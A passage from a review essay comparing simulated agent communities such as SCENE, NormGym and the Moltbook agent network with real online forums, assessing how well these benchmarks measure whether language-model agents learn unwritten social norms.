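In checks on the simulated groups, the other members broke their own norm in only 2.1% of episodes, but the sanction matched the assigned type in just 71.6% of episodes with a breach. Jacniacki and Bilski attribute most of the mismatches to the judge's labelling rather than the members' behaviour. Either way, the comparison between callouts and mockery is less precise than it looks. It is also unclear whether failed episodes affected the main results. According to the appendix, the researchers excluded them, but according to the main text, they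 did not exclude episodes for a mismatched sanction.

For *LoSoNA*, Winiarek and colleagues checked their Gemini judge against a person, who agreed with it on 85 of 100 replies. In 12 of the 15 disagreements, the person accepted a reply that the judge had marked as a breach. When they had Claude Opus 4.8 judge all the replies again, the overall pattern stayed the same. Jacniacki and Bilski report no comparable check for SCENE, although they could run one on the existing transcripts. But testing the effect of SCENE's Gemini-based members would require new episodes with another model in their place, because a different judge would not change how those members had behaved.

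## How far these settings resemble real communities

A newcomer to one of SCENE's group chats has one hidden norm to learn, while a newcomer to a busy forum on Reddit, a site made up of user-run discussion communities, may have more than a dozen. Online forums are useful for checking the simulations against reality because they keep a written record of what members post, and researchers can recover some of what moderators remove.

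### Hidden rules on Reddit

In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) worked out Reddit's norms from comments that moderators had removed. They saved comments as people posted them and checked a day later which were gone. Between May 2016 and March 2017, they collected 2.8 million removed comments from 100 communities.

The data did not include moderators' reasons, so the researchers inferred the norms from which comments were removed. For each community, they trained a program to predict from a comment's words whether the moderators there would remove it. They then ran all 2.8 million comments through all 100 programs to estimate whether each community would have removed comments posted elsewhere. They grouped the communities whose programs agreed, and three people then read samples of the comments and named the norm that each sample seemed to break.

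Eight norms held in almost all the Reddit communities studied, including bans on personal attacks, racist abuse and criticism of moderators. Another 21 held in some groups of communities, and 15 in single communities. For example, AskScience removed theories that people remembered from high school. Six communities, mostly for video games, shared norms against personal anecdotes, talk of trading items and four other things. Counting these six norms and the eight widespread ones, a newcomer to the forum for the game *Overwatch* faced about 14 norms at once. Many of the norms were unwritten, and about half of all Reddit communities had no explicit rules.

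The three-level picture is more reliable than any single norm on the list. The programs averaged 71.4% on F1, a measure that combines the share of predicted removals that were real with the share of real removals the program caught. By the standard definition of F1, always predicting removal would have scored 66.7% on the same balanced samples. The readers couldn't name a norm for 32 of the 100 topics they examined. One norm they named, against "excessive hedging", supposedly held in 43 communities as different as a basketball forum and a support group for depression. The example comment comes from an argument over what somebody meant, so the moderators may have objected to the quarrel rather than the hedging.

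The method also can't find a norm that nobody breaks. Bicchieri's foreigners have the same trouble with prohibitions.

### Late, silent and unreliable sanctions

Some Reddit communities have removed comments that only said thank you. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also removes them and treats pleasantries as clutter. In *Norm violation in online communities*, Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020) tracked deletions among one day's comments on Java and Python questions. About 9.3% were gone within a month and 14% within two, so roughly a third of those deletions came after the first month.

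Of the 3,221 deleted comments, 12% expressed thanks, 2% apologised and 2% welcomed somebody. The other 84% were "no longer needed". Those deletions may not involve a norm, since a request for clarification becomes useless once someone answers it. Some commenters may also have deleted their own comments. Cheriyan and colleagues don't report how many thank-yous were not deleted, so we can't tell from their figures how strictly the site enforces the norm. Still, an agent that thanks and apologises as chatbots usually do would probably break it early on. SCENE would count the agent's apology as a repair, whereas a Stack Overflow moderator might delete the apology too.

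Even serious breaches often go unpunished. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that Reddit's moderators removed one in twenty violating comments in 2016 and one in ten in 2020. At the 2016 rate, a user could break the norms 13 times and still have about an even chance of never losing a comment (0.95¹³ ≈ 51%). Votes and angry replies are sanctions too, so the user might learn the norms from those instead.

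NormGym, by contrast, flags every breach immediately. If GPT-5.6 Sol was treating NormGym like Reddit, keeping its mistaken rule for a while was somewhat reasonable. With only one breach in twenty detected, the 30 or so moves in its memory that broke the rule would all go unpunished 21% of the time, even if the rule were real.

### Newcomers who learn and then stop

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, West and colleagues tracked the language of members in two large online communities in *No Country for Old Members* (2013). New members first adopted the community's language, including its latest innovations. Later their own language stopped changing, while the community's kept changing. According to *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, the switch typically came a third of the way through a person's membership, whether that lasted one year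 or ten.

Much of this may be convention with no norm behind it, but it shows that what newcomers have to learn changes over time, and that newcomers may be the ones changing it. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) describes a community in which newcomers drove the changes in how members spelled their hashtags. A test that scores newcomers against a fixed norm would have counted them as failures.

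### Comparing the eight settings

Each setting reproduces some features of a real community and leaves out others.

| Setting | How it compares with a real community |
|---|---|
| Naming game | Members settle on a shared word much as people do, but nobody minds if someone uses another. |
| Simulated town | Members disagree and have several norms at once, but they state the norms aloud and the whole history lasts two days. |
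| Commons simulations | Members can argue, and in one version can vote to expel each other, but they usually know exactly what everyone has taken. |
| Melting Pot | A zap is as ambiguous as many real sanctions, but players usually can't explain it or ask about it. |
| Concordia | Members can object in any words they like, but a language model also decides whether anyone objects. |
| NormGym | The newcomer has to work out an unfamiliar norm from behaviour, but there is only one and every breach gets an immediate mark. |
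| Community debates | Silence is a realistic sanction and deprives the newcomer of help, but it follows every breach without exception. |
| SCENE | Members show disapproval in familiar ways, but they all have the same norm in their instructions and may not state it. |

Norms are much harder to learn when there are more of them. Suppose a comment thanks someone, links to Wikipedia and tells an anecdote, and then disappears. Any combination of the three could be the reason, which gives seven possible explanations (2³ − 1). In NormGym, the debates and SCENE, the newcomer has only one norm to find. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules in NormGym, which was wrong there but would be reasonable on the *Overwatch* forum.

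The norm never changes in those three tests, so a newcomer with a good guess loses nothing if it stops watching. Committed minorities overturn conventions in the naming game, but the experiments measure whether the group switches, not whether a newcomer notices the change.

These simulations also mostly leave out power and disagreement. A near-universal norm on Reddit forbids criticizing moderators, which suggests that moderators have power and that members dispute how they use it. SCENE's background agents almost never broke their own norm, and no faction wanted a different one. The agent in Rehm's fishery that could pass laws without a vote had more power than any moderator, but it governed agents who had been there from the start.

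A simulated newcomer that fails to learn the conventions also stays for the next question or errand, whatever help or points it loses, whereas real newcomers can leave. Chandrasekharan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the difficulty of learning norms drove many newcomers away. A forum can therefore look as if everyone has learned its norms partly because those who hadn't are gone. The simulations rule this out, which makes learning easier to measure but makes the results less useful for predicting what a real group will look like.

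Agents also spend very little time in the simulated communities. SCENE's episodes last at most eight turns and NormGym's learning stage lasts 200 steps, while people may take months to learn a forum's conventions.

The least realistic restriction may be that the newcomer can't simply ask what the norm is. A new employee who doesn't know whether to reply to everyone on an email can ask a colleague. NormGym provides no way to ask, the debaters ignore any question that breaks their norm, and SCENE's members are not allowed to state theirs. The researchers had good reason for this restriction, since an answer would announce the norm. But knowing when to ask is a large part of fitting in, and none of the three tests measures it. A test could do so without giving the norm away by penalizing each question and having members sometimes give vague or conflicting answers.

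### What happens with hundreds of agents

The communities in the Reddit study averaged 5.8 million subscribers, while each debate has three members and NormGym has at most ten. This difference in size may matter less for learning than it seems, because a newcomer to a large forum deals with only a few people at a time, but it matters a great deal for cooperation.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Querying a model for every move would have been expensive, so they had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) describe strategies in words and then turn them into short programs. The researchers asked for half of the 9,216 strategies to serve the group and half to serve the individual agent.

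In one of their three games, a public goods game, each player keeps or contributes one unit and the pot doubles. A contributor gets back 2/n of its own unit in a group of n, so contributing has a net cost of

1 − 2/n,

which is 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low.

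Much of this follows from the arithmetic, and the design left out enforcement, the main thing that might have prevented it. The agents couldn't communicate, and each saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so none could identify or rebuke a free-rider. The study is therefore good evidence about large groups without enforced norms, but it provides little evidence about whether large groups of agents could create or learn such norms.

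### Members who think alike

A more basic objection, which applies to communities of any size, is that agents running on the same model share knowledge and habits, so they can agree without learning anything from one another. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that simulated agents tend to converge towards an "average persona" and that most studies that measured variation found less of it among agents than among people.

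Suppose a model picks its favourite of two options 80% of the time. Two copies choosing independently will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An experimenter who expected 50% would mistake the difference for the start of a convention.

This problem is serious for the simulated town and the fisheries, where agents share a model and the norms are familiar from its training text. The naming game partly avoids it by using pairs of words that a single agent chooses equally often, although copies of a model still react to their histories in the same way. It hardly affects NormGym, whose background agents are route planners, or the word "plok" in the debates, which a newcomer could not have known from training. SCENE is in between, because its newcomers are models from several companies but one model plays everyone else.

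Agents that run on the same model do not necessarily adopt the same norm. In *OpenSocialJax*, one of five copies of Claude Opus 5.5 wrote down a rule about sparing the last apples, but the group did not adopt it. The objection that the agents share a model is strongest when a group agrees on something the model already favours.

### A simulator that knows too much

Zhou and colleagues also objected in 2024 that a simulator that has access to every character's thoughts removes the information gaps of real life. In a real café, a regular who glares at Dana doesn't know whether she has heard of the rule about the doors, and Dana doesn't know whether the glare is meant for her. If one model wrote both parts, it would have both pieces of information, and Dana might understand the glare far too easily.

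Most of the eight settings give each agent its own prompt, which avoids the crudest form of this problem, but subtler forms remain. Concordia's game master reads what everyone attempts and decides what each agent notices. In the simulated town, the program prompts Carlos's model to work out what he and Abigail disagreed about, when a real smoker might have missed the point. SCENE's members all have the same written norm, whereas real members often understand a norm slightly differently and have to guess what the others think.

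A simulated newcomer sometimes has less information than a real one would. In NormGym, the newcomer has no written record of other people's penalties, whereas a person who saw someone being told off would probably remember it.

### What a simplified group can show

The usual reply to these complaints is that experiments are simple on purpose. Nobody could tell from Reddit alone whether a particular newcomer learned a norm from a deleted comment, from other people's posts or from years on similar forums. An experimenter who controls all three can find out. Simplified groups have also taught us about people, as in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment with strangers naming a face.

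This is a good defence of claims about mechanisms, but a weaker one of predictions about how an agent would do in an office or on a forum, because NormGym is not uniformly easier or harder than real life. Its single norm and unfailing penalties make it easier, while the newcomer's short memory and inability to ask questions make it harder. An agent could therefore score low because of a difficulty that real communities don't have, or lose a high score once the sanctions became as unreliable as Reddit's.

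An experiment must also produce the same result when irrelevant details change. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each agent the same personality, written as prose, a bulleted list or a table. With GPT-5.2, format alone changed the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, with 30 runs per condition. The same change shifted another model's rate by only one point, so checking one model does not show that others are robust.

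Ye and colleagues argue that the strength of a claim should depend on how many such checks it has passed. A study that only suggests a possibility needs a few, one that explains why something happened needs more, and one that guides policy needs the most. Rewriting the instructions in a different layout would be an easy test for NormGym or SCENE. If the scores changed by close to 76 points, the differences between models would mean very little.

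Many researchers have used a much weaker check. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 papers on such simulations and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective judgements, mostly of whether the agents seemed believable. The 30 people who rated the agents in the simulated town made this kind of judgement. Believability is almost irrelevant to a test of norm learning, because an agent can sound natural while breaking every local rule. It would be more useful to know whether the models that score best in a simulation also fit in best with a real group.

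### Societies of agents outside the laboratory

Large communities of language-model agents already exist on social networks built for them. These communities are less controlled than the eight settings, and their members have much longer to influence one another.

Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents over a year on the social network Chirper.ai. Connected agents resembled and influenced each other, as people do, although toxic posts followed different patterns. Learning a norm requires social influence, but this is hard to measure on a network because similar agents may have sought each other out.

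Moltbook, which appeared in early 2026, is a much larger network modelled on Reddit. Several teams have studied its first months and reached conclusions that seem to conflict.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most favourable account. The researchers examined 148,000 agents over one month and grouped the posts in each of 189 communities by similarity. In 130 of the communities, a language model labelled at least one group of posts as showing a clear norm. But a recurring kind of post may be only a habit or a template. The researchers checked the model's labelling on a type of post with an unmistakable computer-readable signature, which is much easier to identify than the difference between a norm and a habit.

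Those signed posts, which came from a token-trading scheme that flooded the site and made up 96% of all posts on 9 February, led to better evidence. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the flood in communities unrelated to trading, and 305 of those posts complained about it. Complaints also appeared in half of the 60 communities that discussed the scheme without having been flooded. These complaints look like third parties objecting to a breach, as Hadfield and Weingast's account requires. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) similarly found that agents were more likely to reply with reminders of norms when a post contained risky instructions.

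However, the scheme produced almost 600,000 posts, so there was only about one post of complaint for every 2,000 of them. Counting any objections in the comments would raise that rate. Complaints about spam are also very common in the text that models learn from, and Feng and colleagues don't show that the spammers changed their behaviour in response.

Other evidence suggests that agents rarely change. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) took successive sets of ten posts by the same agent and checked whether the later set was closer in meaning or wording to the agent's best-received earlier posts than to its worst-received ones. The results were nearly the same when they shuffled the scores at random. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's own later posts more like that post. These measures average over whole posts, so they could miss a small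 change such as a new greeting, but they would probably have detected any strong tendency to follow the votes.

### Learning to fit in, or arriving that way

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed Moltbook for 100 days and analysed 42 of its communities in detail. The communities' vocabularies diverged. Over time, posts became reliably more alike within 12 of the communities and less alike within eight.

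If agents were learning local norms, those that stayed longest should have grown most alike. But among agents that posted in at least ten of the 18 weeks, similarity did not increase significantly in any of the communities that had become more uniform overall. Newcomers resembled their community from their first post, with a similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a randomly chosen other community. Agents whose posts were more typical also stayed slightly longer (3.7 weeks against 3.4). Li, Han and colleagues conclude that a community can acquire its own way of writing by attracting and keeping suitable members, even if nobody adapts.

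That is plausible, and the simulations leave out this route to conformity. But newcomers' first posts can't show whether they adapt. Moltbook's standard instructions have an agent check the feed before it considers posting, so its first post may match the community because it has just read other members' posts. That would also be adaptation, though it would happen within minutes and might not last. *Got a Secret?* (2026) makes a similar point about privacy, that agents can be influenced by a community's norms without internalising them, just by seeing what others have posted.

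Moltbook is a poor place to learn from sanctions. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 6.7 million comments from its first 40 days, and only 1,084 had received a downvote. More than 91% of authors never returned to their own threads, so most would not have seen a rebuke. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, which is hard to reconcile with the communities having distinct identities. The difference from *Attraction, Not Adaptation* may be due to selection, since that study covers a longer period and only 42 fairly active communities out of several thousand.

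The platform's instruction file, which agents download every 30 minutes, did change behaviour. When the platform limited how often agents could post, activity changed at once. Agents ignored general advice to upvote good posts until it became an explicit step in their checklist. Behaviour also depends on files written by the agents' owners. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some people bypassed the checks meant to keep humans out. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes earlier work in which behaviour depended mainly on one of these files and hardly at all on social feedback.

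The studies disagree about whether Moltbook's agents have lasting memories. If most don't, their failure to adapt is weak evidence about language models in general, since an agent can't learn from a rebuke it doesn't retain. Moltbook does show that putting many agents together for months is not enough to make them learn from one another. The designed tests give the newcomer a memory and a reason to respond to the others' reactions, but most Moltbook agents may have had neither.

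### A closer test

The most direct test would be to place an agent in an existing group of people who had agreed to it and knew which member was the machine. A hobby club's chat would be suitable because breaking a convention there would cause little harm.

Before the agent joined, researchers would privately ask each member what others usually do and what they would disapprove of. The researchers would score the agent against these answers, which would also show where the members disagree. The agent would read the chat for a while, as many people do before they first post, and could then take part and ask questions. The researchers would use a human newcomer to a similar group as a baseline.

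Testing an agent in two groups with opposite habits, such as one that welcomes thank-you messages and one that finds them tiresome, would show whether it had learned anything or was only behaving as it usually does. SCENE uses opposing pairs for this purpose. The test would have to run for months to show whether the agent notices when a norm changes.

Disclosing that the agent is a machine could also change how members respond to it. They may forgive a machine for things they would resent in a friend, or object to things they would accept from one another. The agent might then learn how the group treats machines rather than how its members treat each other. That may be more useful for an agent that will always identify itself as a machine, but it would be a serious flaw in a comparison with human newcomers. Researchers could reduce this flaw by asking members to rate some of the messages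 later without names attached.

As an easier first step, researchers could show an agent several weeks of a forum's archived conversations and ask which new comments the moderators later removed. The programs that Chandrasekharan and colleagues trained provide a rough baseline. Using a forum that became public only after the model was trained would prevent the model from remembering the answers. This would test whether the agent recognises a breach, but not whether it would avoid one in its own comments.
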